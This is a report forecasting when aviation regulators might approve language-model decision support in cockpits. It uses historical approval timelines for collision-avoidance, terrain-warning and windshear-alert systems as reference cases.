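# Forecasting Regulatory Approval of Generative AI in Safety-Critical Decision Support

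## What is being forecast, and how past approvals are counted

A large language model (LLM), such as ChatGPT, is an AI system trained on text to produce text. Developers now want to use LLMs for decision support, meaning software that informs or advises a person who makes the decision or can override it. Most offices can use such software without permission, but a regulator usually has to accept a new tool before pilots, air traffic controllers or clinicians may rely on it, because their errors can kill. Aviation has the longest evidence of how slow that acceptance can be. Its regulators have been approving automated warnings and advice for cockpits for half a century and have left dated records of each step.

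One question to forecast is when a regulator will let a language model recommend an action to an airline crew in flight. Prototypes already do this in simulators. In *LeRAAT*, Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues (2025) connected OpenAI's GPT-4o to a flight simulator and invited three professional pilots to fly a simulated Airbus A320neo with it. In one scenario, two hydraulic pumps failed on final approach to Seattle in poor weather. The system read the aircraft's warnings, retrieved passages from the manuals and advised the crew to continue the landing, since more systems might fail the longer they stayed in the air. Pilots who followed the advice resolved the situation faster than those who did not, but with only three pilots this is anecdotal, and the team does not present it as a measure of success.

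Someone who asks when this will reach a real A320 could get answers many years apart, depending on which permission they have in mind.

### Routes to approval

In this report, an approval is a regulator's first permission to use a system in real operations for a stated purpose. There are four main ways to get one.

**Equipment on an aircraft.** A new cockpit device needs several approvals from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Different FAA offices certify the design, its production, each individual aircraft, the airline and the personnel, according to the National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024). The FAA can authorize a company to manufacture a device to a published minimum standard, but installing it takes a separate approval for the particular aircraft model, according to the FAA's *Technical Standard Orders (TSO)*. Where a design is so new that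 the existing rules do not fit, the FAA writes "special conditions" for it. One application from 2020, for an electric motor to propel small aircraft, had reached public comment on its special conditions by 2024.

A certified device may still be of little use until the operating rules change. The National Academies give the example of enhanced flight vision systems, which show pilots a sensor image of the runway through fog or darkness. The FAA first certified one in 2001, but the flight rules still required pilots to see the runway with their own eyes before landing, so airlines could not use the equipment as they wanted. In 2010 the FAA published a process for considering requests case by case, and in December 2016 a new rule let pilots use the systems without special approval. This general permission came 15 years after the first certification, and the delay had little to do with whether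 the sensors worked.

An LLM fits this route badly. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, developers of ordinary airborne software give evidence that they met set objectives, and only the exact version they tested may fly. An LLM's answers are not each based on a written requirement, and they can change with the wording of a question. Schlichting and colleagues note that invented content is hard to spot without a separate check.

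**Permission to an operator.** Airlines can also ask to use applications on tablets, which the FAA calls electronic flight bags. The FAA's *Authorization for Use of Electronic Flight Bags* (2024) does not require these applications to be certified as part of the aircraft's design if their failure would have no more than a minor effect on safety. They may not replace required installed equipment. The developer of a new kind of application sends the FAA a hazard assessment, and the FAA must agree that a failure would have no more than a minor effect. An LLM that finds the right page of a manual might pass. One that advises a crew to continue an approach with failed hydraulics would struggle, because it is meant to influence the crew's decision and bad advice could endanger the flight.

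**Purchase by an air traffic agency.** The FAA runs American air traffic control as well as regulating aviation, so it can buy a tool and put it to use itself. In June 2026, *FAA picks ASI for $875M airspace system* (Pope, 2026) reported a 12-year contract with Air Space Intelligence for SMART, an AI-supported system for planning traffic flows. According to *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026), the FAA introduced SMART around Washington on September 21 and extended it to all 22 of the country's en-route control centers on November 10. Nationwide use therefore began less than five months after the contract was reported. Twenty-four House Democrats then wrote that they had seen no substantive proof of proper validation. SMART does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system, so it is much easier to introduce than a tool that advises a crew in trouble.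 Still, the rollout shows how much shorter the wait can be when the buyer is also the regulator.

**Clearance of a medical device.** The US Food and Drug Administration clears most of the devices it reviews by comparing each with a similar device already on the market, and reserves a fuller review for novel or high-risk products. It evaluates the product and its stated use but does not certify the clinician who will use it, so a cleared device needs fewer further approvals than a newly certified cockpit display.

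For an airline crew, only the equipment and operator routes matter, so the answer to the opening question is the date a regulator first permits an LLM, through either route, to recommend actions during ordinary airline service. Simulator trials and experimental flights do not count, although the evidence for approval has to come from them. The National Academies describe a company that petitioned in May 2021 to carry commercial cargo on an experimental aircraft, flown by its automation and a ground operator with a safety pilot on board. The company argued that flights without paying cargo would be unaffordable and might not represent real operations. The FAA refused in June 2022, so the company had to gather its certification data outside US commercial service. A developer who asked to gather data on a cockpit LLM during commercial flights would probably get much the same answer.

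### Why start from past cases

Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argued in *Timid choices and bold forecasts* that forecasts based on the details of the case at hand, which psychologists call the inside view, are too optimistic because people treat their own problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. Forecasters naturally take the inside view of an approval when they study how often the model errs, how fast it is improving, which rules are missing and how long each remaining step should take.

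*The outside view* retells how Kahneman learned this firsthand. He was on a team writing a school course on decision making, and everyone on it expected to finish in about two years. One member was an expert on such projects. When Kahneman asked how similar teams had fared, the expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The expert had known this but had still guessed about two years, like everyone else. The team took eight years, and nobody ever used the course.

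In reference class forecasting, the forecaster collects past cases similar to the new one (the reference class), uses the spread of their outcomes as the starting estimate, and then adjusts for the special features of the new case. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to work by Kahneman and Amos Tversky in 1979, and its practical use to the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg, who tested it on large transport projects. Rail projects have run over budget by 40% on average, and Olympic Games by 157%. *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) reports that the American Planning Association endorsed the method in 2005. Britain made it compulsory for cost estimates of new government-sponsored transport projects.

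The method has a good record, with exceptions. A study of 420 building projects in Turkey, one of the tests Cantarelli and colleagues review, found that it improved cost forecasts. Related work by the same researchers found it the most accurate method early in a project, but statistical models did better once the design was complete. A study of Icelandic transport projects found no clear reason to switch to it, perhaps because the existing estimates were already close. Critics also object that the method adjusts for past overruns without explaining them.

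Cockpit LLMs are at a very early stage, which is when the method has worked best. But aviation lacks the hundreds of comparable projects that builders can draw on, so any figure taken from aviation's past will be rough. The critics' point about causes also applies, and is the reason to record what sped up or stopped each case as well as how long it took.

The better argument for starting with history is that merit explains only part of the wait. In *System Transition* (2008), MIT researchers Mozdzanowska and Hansman studied 27 past changes to American air transport. They found that accidents often created momentum for change, and that opponents sometimes used the approval process to stall or block it. A language model's benchmark scores provide no information about either factor. LLMs are improving faster than radar or cockpit displays ever did, which may well shorten the wait, but this is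 a reason to adjust the historical figure rather than discard it.

### Five stages of authority

A forecast of approval needs to specify the role the system would be approved for. The World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026) argues that aviation must define the authority under which an intelligent machine operates, as well as certify the machine. Past cases support this, since many systems entered service as a source of information and later gained authority over the crew. This report uses five role stages to track such changes.

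| Role stage | What the system does | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Background analysis | Processes records away from the live operation | Software searches an airline's flight data for hard landings |
| Information | Presents facts to the person deciding | A tablet displays a weather map |
| Recommendation | Proposes an action that the person is free to decline | A planning tool suggests a route around congestion |
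| Binding advice | Proposes an action that procedures require the person to take, except in stated circumstances | A collision-avoidance system tells the pilot to climb |
| Automatic action | Acts without waiting for the person | A stick pusher lowers the nose when the wing is close to stalling |

Some products fall near the boundary between information and recommendation. At a European Union Aviation Safety Agency conference in September 2026, Kairós Aeroespacial presented a cockpit system that organizes information, compares options and points out uncertainty. Kairós says that "the pilot remains the decision-maker" (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*), but that would be true whether the system gave information or recommendations. The working rule is to classify a system by what it presents to the crew. A system that lists the airports within range gives information,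 while one that puts a particular airport first, with reasons, makes a recommendation.

Whether a system's advice is a recommendation or binding depends on the procedures for using it. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of warning that these systems give. A traffic alert helps the pilot find a nearby aircraft by eye. A resolution advisory recommends a specific maneuver, such as a descent of at least 1,500 feet per minute. The advisory is binding because procedures oblige pilots to follow it, so a system can move up a stage, from recommendation to binding advice, without any change to its software.

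Researchers are already testing later stages before regulators have worked through the earlier ones. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tests LLMs on emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit where the model operates aircraft systems itself while a human pilot controls the flight path. In a real aircraft, this would be automatic action or close to it.

### Five dates for each case

Each past technology gets up to five dates:

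- **First proposal:** the earliest dated public proposal to use the technology for the function it later performed.
- **Working prototype:** the first demonstration of that function, in a simulator, a laboratory or an aircraft.
- **First approval:** the first permission to use it in real operations for that purpose.
- **Mandate:** the first legal requirement to carry or use it.
- **First binding or automatic use:** the first time that procedures oblige people to follow it, or that it acts by itself.

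The most important waiting time is from first proposal to first approval. Mandates are easier to find because governments publish them, but they usually come later, so using their dates would make technologies look slower to gain approval than they were. Mandate dates also depend the most on when accidents happen. Katz and colleagues attribute the American requirement for collision-avoidance equipment to two mid-air collisions, over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos in 1986.

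The prototype has its own date because when an accident creates demand for a solution, that solution may already be ready or may still have to be invented. Mozdzanowska and Hansman found that this timing affects how long the whole change takes.

Under the approval rule, the date to record for landing in low visibility with enhanced vision is that of the first individual permission between the 2001 certificate and the 2016 rule. The 2001 certificate did not permit such landings, and by the time the 2016 rule removed the need for special permission, some operators could already seek it.

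Some cases have gaps. Tablets, for instance, have no mandate date because nobody is required to carry one. Technologies that are still waiting stay in the record with their waiting time so far, and so do cancelled programs. Dropping them would repeat the mistake of Kahneman's team, which had not considered the 40% that failed.

### When the clock starts for language models

The same rules have to apply to LLMs, and the starting date is open to argument. The last two columns of the table show calculated values: the time elapsed by December 5, 2026, and the year of approval if the wait were 20 years. Twenty is a round number chosen only to show how much the choice of starting date matters.

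| Possible start | Date | Years elapsed | Approval after a 20-year wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper introducing the transformer, the design behind today's LLMs | June 2017 | 9.5 | 2037 |
| Release of ChatGPT | November 2022 | 4.0 | 2042 |
| Patent application for an LLM co-pilot | April 2023 | 3.7 | 2043 |
| First published cockpit prototype | March 2024 | 2.7 | 2044 |

The transformer paper is the weakest candidate for a starting date. It introduced an underlying technology, tested it on machine translation, and proposed no use in aircraft. The release of ChatGPT is a better candidate because it let people throughout aviation see for themselves what such a model might do, but it was still not a proposal to use one in flight.

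Arteaga's patent (2026) did make that proposal. It claims an "AI Co-Pilot" built on a fine-tuned language model that listens and speaks to the pilot, and its application is dated April 9, 2023. But the rule requires a public proposal, and patent offices keep new applications confidential for a time.

*Virtual Co-Pilot* (Li, Feng and colleagues), which appeared on March 25, 2024, seems to be the earliest published prototype. The system combined the pilot's instructions with cockpit instrument data to find the applicable procedure. It analyzed the situation correctly 90.5% of the time and retrieved the right procedure information 86.5% of the time. Finding a procedure is arguably closer to providing information than to making a recommendation, and on that stricter reading the first working prototype came later. *AdaptiveCoPilot* tested LLM guidance on eight pilots in virtual reality in January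 2025, and the A320neo simulation with the failed hydraulic pumps followed in March.

March 2024 is therefore the main starting date, with November 2022 as the alternative. An earlier magazine article or conference talk may well turn up and move the first proposal back by some months. That would matter little if the wait lasts decades, but a good deal if LLMs progress as quickly as SMART did.

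## Collision warnings: from first proposal to legal requirement, 1955–1993

Airline crews waited decades for the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which warns them of nearby aircraft and tells them when to climb or descend. Engineers were proposing collision warnings by 1956. United Airlines began flying passengers with a fully certified TCAS in January 1988, and large airliners in American airspace had to carry one by the end of 1993.

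By the time of the 1986 collision over Cerritos, California, the FAA had been developing TCAS for five years, and an airline had already carried prototypes on scheduled flights. The accident led to the legal requirement for TCAS, though a common short history wrongly traces the system itself to the collision.

### How TCAS works

Airliners and many small aircraft carry a transponder, a radio that replies automatically to signals from air traffic control radar. TCAS sends similar signals from the aircraft itself. Kuchar and Drumm (2007), in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, describe the sequence:

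1. Once a second, TCAS interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft. The delay before each reply gives the distance, a code in the reply usually gives the altitude, and a directional antenna gives a rough bearing.
2. TCAS estimates the time left until the two aircraft are closest. The basic measure, called tau, is the distance divided by the speed at which it is shrinking. Two airliners six nautical miles apart and closing at 720 knots, for example, have a tau of 30 seconds.
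3. If a collision looks likely within 20 to 48 seconds, depending on altitude, the crew gets a traffic alert. A voice says "traffic, traffic" and the other aircraft's symbol turns yellow, so that the pilots can look for it.
4. If the situation worsens, a resolution advisory follows 15 to 35 seconds before the predicted collision. The computer projects both a climb and a descent, allowing the pilot five seconds to react, and selects the direction that leaves more vertical space. It then selects the gentlest maneuver that achieves the required separation.
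5. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units exchange data so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

The pilot disconnects the autopilot and flies the maneuver by hand. TCAS advises only vertical maneuvers because its bearings are too rough to choose reliably between left and right. It cannot detect an aircraft that lacks a working transponder, and it can give only a traffic alert against one that does not report its altitude. Harman's *TCAS* (1989), an account from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, cites a 1983 estimate that the other aircraft would have a transponder in 92% of close encounters involving an airliner with TCAS, but one that reported altitude in only 61%.

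Katz and colleagues cite modelling from 2009 in which TCAS cut the risk of a midair collision by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft carried it, and about 62 when both did and both crews responded. The larger figure depends heavily on how the crews respond. Kuchar and Drumm report that around Boston in 2005 and 2006, only 13% of responses to climb advisories were as quick and strong as the software assumed. In 24% of cases the pilot went the opposite way, sometimes probably because the pilot could see the other aircraft.

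The FAA and Congress had weaker numbers when they decided to require TCAS. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal programs for Congress, summarized them in *Air Safety* (1988). A 1983 study by the MITRE Corporation, an FAA contractor, estimated the risk of a near collision, defined as a pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally, at 1 in 100,000 flight hours without TCAS and 1 in 236,000 with it. If all other aircraft reported their altitude, the risk with TCAS fell to 1 in 1.9 million. About 40% of the near collisions avoided in that case depended on adding altitude-reporting equipment to other aircraft. MITRE was also developing the decision rules for TCAS, and GAO did not check its study.

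### Fifteen years without a workable design

Airlines were looking for a collision warning before the accident that made the problem famous. They wanted a backup to air traffic control and protection in airspace that controllers did not cover. GAO dates the start of their search only to "the 1950s". By 1956 government researchers had spent four years testing proximity warnings, according to Florida International University's *Traffic Alert/Collision Avoidance System*. The trade publication AIN (2026) reports that John Morrel, a scientist at Bendix Aviation, published a white paper on a collision avoidance concept in 1956, a month before the accident.

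On June 30, 1956, a United DC-7 and a TWA Super Constellation collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. The accident led Congress to create the FAA two years later. It also made the scattered search for a collision warning system urgent, and within months the airlines thought they had a solution. *Time* reported that their trade body, the Air Transport Association, had approved a collision alarm that existed only as a blueprint from Collins Radio.

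No such device reached airline service for another three decades. The FAA's introductory booklet on TCAS II, the airliner version, explains why the early designs failed. Many were meant to detect other aircraft without their cooperation, but two crews who take evasive action without coordinating may both climb. Others were meant to predict how far apart two aircraft would pass, which required bulky equipment and accurate bearings that were hard to get in turbulence. Morrel's contribution was tau, which needs only the distance between the aircraft and how fast it is changing.

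In the late 1960s and early 1970s, several manufacturers had equipment that worked in staged encounters between test aircraft. One system, EROS, gave each aircraft an extremely accurate clock and an assigned time to transmit, so a receiver could calculate the distance from the signal's delay. The clocks were expensive, and the system gave no protection against an aircraft without one. The FAA and the airlines concluded that the manufacturers' systems would produce so many needless alarms near busy airports that crews would stop believing them.

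These problems persisted as more accidents occurred. A collision over New York in 1960 killed 134 people, according to FAA (2012) slides on the system's history. Midair collisions rose by 46% in 1968, The Air Current reports. The following year, the National Transportation Safety Board urged the FAA to support the rapid development of low-cost equipment for all civil aircraft.

### Choosing among rival designs

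In 1971 two House subcommittees heard testimony that collision avoidance equipment should be compulsory. The FAA answered that the commercial products were not ready, and the proposal went no further, according to the *Los Angeles Times*, in *Collision-Avoidance Gear* (1986). But the hearings led the FAA to begin developing and evaluating the technology directly. Until then it had mostly followed and supported the industry's efforts, according to *TCAS Development and the Federal Role* (1989), by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment.

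The FAA tested three commercial systems, from Honeywell, McDonnell Douglas and RCA. Each could detect only aircraft that carried the same equipment, and no aircraft carried it yet. The alternative was to use the air traffic control transponders already aboard more than 100,000 aircraft, about 65% of the fleet. This idea became the Beacon Collision Avoidance System (BCAS), the direct ancestor of TCAS.

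Kuchar and Drumm date the FAA's turn to BCAS to 1974. Engineers first demonstrated the system that year, and the FAA brought in Lincoln Laboratory to work on tracking other aircraft and MITRE to work on the avoidance logic. But the FAA was still testing the rival systems, and according to GAO it decided only in 1976 to develop BCAS instead.

That decision was controversial inside the FAA. At a closed meeting in December 1975, according to the *Los Angeles Times*, one of the chief researchers said that none of the commercial systems had worked as delivered. He thought Honeywell's, after refinement, was clearly the best of the three and could be highly effective by 1983–84, but he still recommended giving BCAS priority. The FAA estimated that Honeywell's system would have to go into 190,000 aircraft and would cost $600 million, about twice as much as the transponder approach. James Pope, a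 senior FAA official, accused the agency of delaying a better system to suit its own research plans. A Department of Transportation investigation rejected his allegations of mismanagement in 1986.

The transponder approach was cheaper for aircraft owners but harder for engineers. Its signal formats were designed just after the Second World War for ground-based radar. Harman explains that signals between two aircraft also bounce off the surface below and garble the reply. In tests over a calm ocean, the echo was sometimes stronger than the direct signal. Some experts thought echoes would make the concept impractical. Lincoln Laboratory began measuring them in flight in 1975 and designed around them, partly by relying on an antenna on top of the fuselage. Replies from several aircraft could also overlap. The eventual remedy was to interrogate weakly at first and then more strongly, so that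 fewer transponders answered at once.

This work was unfinished on September 25, 1978, when a Pacific Southwest Airlines Boeing 727 and a Cessna collided over San Diego, killing 144 people. The airliner's crew had reported seeing the Cessna and then said they thought it had passed to their right. About 17 seconds before impact, a computer alerted approach controllers to the conflict. They radioed the Cessna at about the moment of the collision. A system that warned the pilots directly might have given them some of that time to react.

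A month later, the head of the FAA testified at a joint congressional hearing in the city, printed as *Aviation Safety* (1978), that aircraft still had no safe, efficient and reliable system available. He worried that false alarms would send crews climbing or diving into other traffic near busy airports. His preferred solution used ground computers, which would identify when two aircraft were close together on purpose. The airline pilots' union and the developer of a BCAS design opposed him, and the committee chairman called the dispute a "heated controversy".

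The FAA settled the question in June 1981, when its new administrator, J. Lynn Helms, announced that the agency would develop an improved BCAS called TCAS, which would work in dense traffic and need no ground equipment.

### Trials on scheduled flights

Helms said that the FAA would crawl with TCAS, then walk, then jog, then run. The first stage began in November 1981, when Piedmont Airlines carried prototypes on two Boeing 727s in scheduled service. The trial ended in the spring of 1982 after about 900 flight hours. The crews could not see the displays, but observers on board monitored the system and equipment recorded each alert. The results helped engineers write the first technical standard, which appeared in 1983.

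The next airline trial did not begin until March 1987. One Piedmont 727 flew about 1,200 hours with displays visible to the crew. The pilots could maneuver in response to alerts, but only in visual flight conditions. They liked the help in finding other aircraft, and the trial showed no noticeable effect on their workload or on air traffic control. But alerts were more frequent than expected, and the sounds and displays needed improvement. The FAA used the results to write certification criteria and to check its pilot training and procedures.

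United's trial, from January to July 1988, used equipment certified for the full range of airline operations. FAA's *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (1989), the final rule on carrying the equipment, reports 933 traffic alerts and 68 resolution advisories in 2,066 flight hours, or about one alert every 2 hours and about one advisory every 30. United found that TCAS substantially improved safety, provided that engineers changed the software to prevent disruptive and unnecessary advisories. Northwest Airlines then flew two more aircraft for about 2,500 hours.

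The airline trials changed the software and procedures more than the basic design. Engineers raised the low-altitude limit for alerts and planned further changes to reduce alerts during approaches. A separate revision, under way before United's flights began, fixed a dangerous weakness in the older software, which could invalidate its advice and leave the crew with none if the other aircraft changed its path after an advisory. The new version could calculate another maneuver.

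These trials could not show that TCAS prevented collisions. They totaled roughly 6,700 flight hours, and at MITRE's estimate of one near collision per 100,000 hours, about 0.07 near collisions would be expected in that time. The trials tested whether the alerts were tolerable and whether crews could use them. The argument that TCAS saved lives depended on simulation.

The trials were also too small to find every fault. The Office of Technology Assessment warned in 1989 that airlines might discover a flaw only after equipping their entire fleets. It recommended an intermediate step of fitting TCAS to 15 to 30% of the commercial fleet during 1990 and watching the results. Airlines began full-time use in June 1990, and pilots soon complained of false alerts, some of them set off by transponders on ships and bridges. After a software update in 1993, Delta reported an 80% drop in alerts.

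### What Cerritos changed

On August 31, 1986, a Piper Cherokee hit an Aeromexico DC-9 over Cerritos, and 82 people died. TCAS already had a technical standard and had completed an airline trial. Nineteen days later, FAA administrator Donald Engen announced that airlines would have to install it, ending the agency's policy since 1981 of leaving installation voluntary.

The accident did not noticeably speed up the technical work. In October 1986 the *Los Angeles Times* reported that Piedmont's second trial should begin by Christmas and the trials of production-quality units in about nine months. The second trial began in March 1987, and the production-quality trials began in January 1988. The airline pilots' union called TCAS II dangerous, partly because a sudden climb or dive could disturb aircraft stacked at different altitudes while waiting to land. It wanted the FAA to skip to TCAS III,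 a planned version that would also advise turns. GAO later reported that TCAS III needed about five more years of research and development, so following the union's advice would have lengthened the wait considerably.

In August 1987 the FAA proposed requiring TCAS II on large airliners within three years of a final rule. It expected to finish the rule in October 1988, which would have made the deadline about October 1991. Congress then passed a law, signed on December 30, 1987, that gave the agency 18 months to complete certification and required aircraft with more than 30 passenger seats to have TCAS II working within a further 30 months, by December 30, 1991. The law therefore set roughly the same deadline but took away the FAA's power to postpone it.

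During the public comment period, half of the 70 commenters worried about the schedule, and many wanted the FAA to wait for the trial results. Foreign commenters objected that international standards did not yet exist. The FAA replied that the law did not allow a later date for large aircraft. It relaxed the terms for smaller aircraft, which had until February 1995 to install TCAS I, a simpler version that gives traffic alerts but no advice on maneuvers.

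The FAA published the rule on January 10, 1989, and it took effect on February 9. Congress later moved the deadline for large aircraft to the end of 1993. Kuchar and Drumm give the original deadline as the end of 1992, but both the law and the rule indicate 1991, which makes the extension two years.

The influence of the Cerritos accident is hard to doubt, since Engen reversed his position within three weeks and the law followed 16 months later, though the law's stated findings include the number of near collisions but not Cerritos. Airlines said they had planned to install TCAS anyway, and Piedmont ordered 81 units in November 1987, before the law passed. But the FAA had already proposed its rule by then, so the order is weak evidence of what airlines would have done without a requirement.

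The first certified airline use of a collision warning system came about 32 years after the 1956 Grand Canyon collision, about 9 years after the San Diego collision and less than 18 months after the one at Cerritos. This fits Mozdzanowska and Hansman's point that it matters whether a solution is ready when an accident creates demand for one. No solution was ready in 1956, and the engineering took decades.

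### Where the years went

Members of Congress and industry officials blamed the delay on the FAA, on airlines that did not want to pay, and on administrations that would not release money for research. Engen said there was "enough blame to go around for everybody". FAA engineers blamed the difficulty of the problem and some mistakes of their own. The dates allow a rough estimate of how much of the delay each explanation can account for.

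The table below covers the period from Morrel's paper in 1956 to United's certified flights in January 1988. Its figures are calculated from the dates in this section and rounded to whole years.

| Period | Years | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 to 1971 | 15 | No design suited ordinary airline traffic |
| 1971 to 1976 | 5 | Testing and choosing among rival systems |
| 1976 to 1983 | 7 | Making the transponder design work in dense traffic, while disputing whether to use a ground-based one |
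| 1983 to 1988 | 5 | Trials, revisions and certification |

Missing technology accounts for the first 15 of the 32 years. It also accounts for some of the seven years after 1976, when engineers were still overcoming echoes and overlapping replies but the FAA was also promoting a ground-based alternative. Depending on how much of that period is included, missing technology accounts for 15 to 22 years, and disagreement and testing account for the other 10 to 17.

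Pope would have put more of the blame on the 1976 decision. If the forecast for Honeywell's system was right, choosing it could have given wide protection about a decade before the final TCAS deadline. But that forecast assumed that equipment that had not worked as delivered would be refined, and the high level of protection would have required owners to install it in most of the country's aircraft. The FAA's forecasts for TCAS were poor. It originally expected TCAS II to be available nationwide by mid-1985, and by early 1988 it was predicting early 1990. The 1975 forecast for Honeywell's system, which nobody went on to build, deserves at least as much doubt.

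### The five dates for TCAS

| Event | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| First proposal | About May 1956 | Morrel's white paper |
| Working prototype | 1974 | First demonstration of BCAS |
| First approval | January 1988 | United's certified equipment in scheduled service |
| Mandate | January 1989 | FAA rule, as ordered by the December 1987 law |
| First binding or automatic use | Open at the end of 1993 | The conflict between TCAS advice and controllers' instructions came to a head in the 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany |

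The wait from first proposal to first approval was therefore about 32 years. Counting from an airline proposal dated 1955 would add a year. Counting Piedmont's March 1987 trial as the first approval would subtract less than a year, but that permission covered only a prototype in visual conditions. The prototype date is the most debatable. Some of the commercial systems had already worked in staged encounters, but BCAS is the better choice because TCAS grew out of it.

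The mandate came unusually soon. Congress ordered it just before United began its certified flights, and the FAA published the rule a year later, while Northwest was still running its trial.

The 14 years from prototype to approval may be a closer comparison for language models than the full 32, because developers of cockpit LLMs already have prototypes. Collision avoidance engineers took from 1956 to 1974 to reach that stage.

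## Terrain and windshear warnings, 1967–2005

Warnings that an aircraft was about to hit the ground took only a few years to reach pilots, compared with about 32 years for warnings of collisions with other aircraft. An engineer conceived the Ground Proximity Warning System (GPWS) in the late 1960s, and airlines began fitting it in 1971. The FAA made it compulsory in December 1974, 23 days after an airliner flew into a mountain near Washington. Warnings of windshear, a sudden change in the wind that can bring down an aircraft near a runway, took much longer, although repeated crashes drew attention to the problem.

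In their MIT study, Mozdzanowska and Hansman used both histories to argue that an accident brings rapid change only if a solution is already available. The dates mostly support this argument, but accidents influenced mandates much more than they influenced first approvals.

### A warning already in service

In the 1960s, crews regularly flew sound aircraft into the ground or the sea by mistake, mostly in darkness or cloud. The industry calls this controlled flight into terrain. Don Bateman, an engineer at the equipment maker Sundstrand, later part of Honeywell, reviewed 20 years of accident reports. According to Mozdzanowska and Hansman, he found about 300 such crashes, which had killed more than 4,000 people. Investigators had usually blamed the pilots. Bateman noticed that the crews had not realized how close the ground was until too late. Honeywell's *Don Bateman's Brainchild Still Saving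 Lives After 50 Years* dates his idea for a warning to the late 1960s.

GPWS depends on the radio altimeter, which was new at the time. An ordinary altimeter uses air pressure to estimate height above sea level. A radio altimeter times the echo of a pulse sent straight down, which gives the height above the surface below. GPWS tracks how fast that height is shrinking and warns the crew if the aircraft is in danger of hitting the ground. An aircraft flying level at 180 knots over ground that rises one foot in every ten loses about 1,800 feet of clearance a minute. If it starts 1,000 feet above the slope, it will hit the ground in 33 seconds, while its pressure altimeter shows no change.

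Sundstrand checked the design against past accidents. The early version would have given an accurate warning in about 33% of them, and improvements raised this to 47% by 1972, 75% by 1973 and as much as 90% by 1974. But the engineers also used past accidents to improve the design, so these figures probably overstate how often it would give an accurate warning in new accidents.

Scandinavian Airlines, Pan American, Braniff and a few others began installing GPWS voluntarily in 1971. By 1974, 15 foreign airlines and two American ones were fitting it, and Boeing had made it standard on new aircraft. A unit cost only $2,000 to $3,000. The FAA still saw no need to require it, reasoning that well-trained pilots who followed procedures would not fly into the ground. The airlines' trade body lobbied against a requirement.

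On December 1, 1974, a controller cleared TWA Flight 514 for its approach to Dulles International Airport. The captain took this as permission to descend to 1,800 feet immediately, although the chart showed mountains and a minimum altitude of 3,400 feet. The Boeing 727 hit a mountain about 25 miles west of the airport, killing all 92 people aboard. According to *Enhanced ground proximity warning systems come of age*, from the private pilots' association AOPA, the plane had no GPWS. It did have a radio altimeter with a simple warning horn. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that the horn sounded twice, six seconds apart, the second time immediately before impact.

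The FAA published its rule on December 24, requiring GPWS on large turbine airliners by December 1, 1975. *This Day in FAA History* records that technical difficulties forced the agency to extend the deadline. All the major airlines complied by the end of 1976. Part of the specification was still undecided when the rule came out. In a 1975 letter welcoming the rule, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) noted that the FAA was still studying whether to require a warning for aircraft that strayed from the correct glide path.

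Speed had another drawback. After competitors entered the new market, the design of GPWS did not change for several years. Sundstrand, which had developed the system at its own expense, got about a quarter of the sales.

### What the first system could not see

A radio altimeter measures only the aircraft's height above the ground directly below. If a steep mountainside lies ahead, that height may hardly change until the aircraft is almost on top of it. *Terrain Awareness and Warning Systems*, from the US National Business Aviation Association (NBAA), calls this the system's "blind spot".

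The enhanced version, EGPWS, locates the aircraft by satellite navigation, compares its position and flight path with a stored map of terrain and obstacles, and warns of high ground ahead. It also displays the terrain to the crew. Bateman's team could not have built it in 1974 because it needed detailed maps of much of the world and enough computer memory to store them. After the Cold War, Sundstrand acquired Soviet terrain maps through intermediaries, and advances in flash memory provided the storage.

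EGPWS was still awaiting certification on December 20, 1995, when an American Airlines Boeing 757 hit a mountain on its way to Cali, Colombia, killing 159 people. The pilots were confused about which radio beacon to fly to and entered incorrect data into the flight computer, which took them off course. Their older GPWS sounded a warning, but they did not respond properly.

The FAA certified EGPWS on November 6, 1996, less than 11 months after the crash. American and United began installing it voluntarily, and Airbus made it standard. In February 1997 a White House commission led by Vice President Al Gore recommended requiring it, according to the FAA's chronology. The agency did not issue the mandate until March 23, 2000. New aircraft had to comply from March 2002 and existing ones by March 2005.

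Mozdzanowska and Hansman mistakenly attribute some of the political pressure to the death of Commerce Secretary Ron Brown on the Cali flight. Brown died the following April, when a US Air Force aircraft hit a hillside in Croatia. That was also controlled flight into terrain, so it may well have added to the pressure, but the US government still took four years to respond to the two prominent accidents.

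### Windshear: a hazard nobody understood

The most dangerous kind of windshear is the microburst, a column of air that falls from a cloud, hits the ground and spreads outward. An aircraft flying through one near the runway first meets a headwind, which increases its lift, so the pilot may reduce power. The headwind then becomes a tailwind, and the aircraft loses speed and lift. The outflow can reach 45 knots in each direction, so the aircraft can face a total wind change of 90 knots. A microburst usually lasts less than 15 minutes. Pilots often increased the danger by lowering the nose to regain speed when they were too low to lose height safely.

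The FAA began joint research on forecasting and detecting windshear in 1971. On June 24, 1975, an Eastern Air Lines Boeing 727 crashed in a thunderstorm while approaching Kennedy airport in New York, killing 113 of the 124 people aboard. Theodore Fujita, a meteorologist at the University of Chicago, concluded that there had been several downbursts in the plane's path. The head of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration doubted that downbursts existed.

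The FAA could not order airlines to install a windshear detector, because nobody had one that worked. In 1976 it spent six months testing ways to measure windshear, and in 1977 it began trials of a set of wind gauges around an airport. If the gauges' readings differed by more than 15 knots, a computer alerted the controllers, who could radio the pilots. This Low Level Windshear Alert System went into full-time use at seven airports in September 1978 and was at 59 by 1983.

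The gauges measured wind only near the ground, and their warnings could come too late. In July 1982 a Pan American 727 crashed after takeoff from New Orleans, killing 153 people, eight of them on the ground. The gauges' alarm reached controllers two seconds after the crash. In response, Congress ordered a study from the National Academy of Sciences, which recommended more research and, in the meantime, more gauges.

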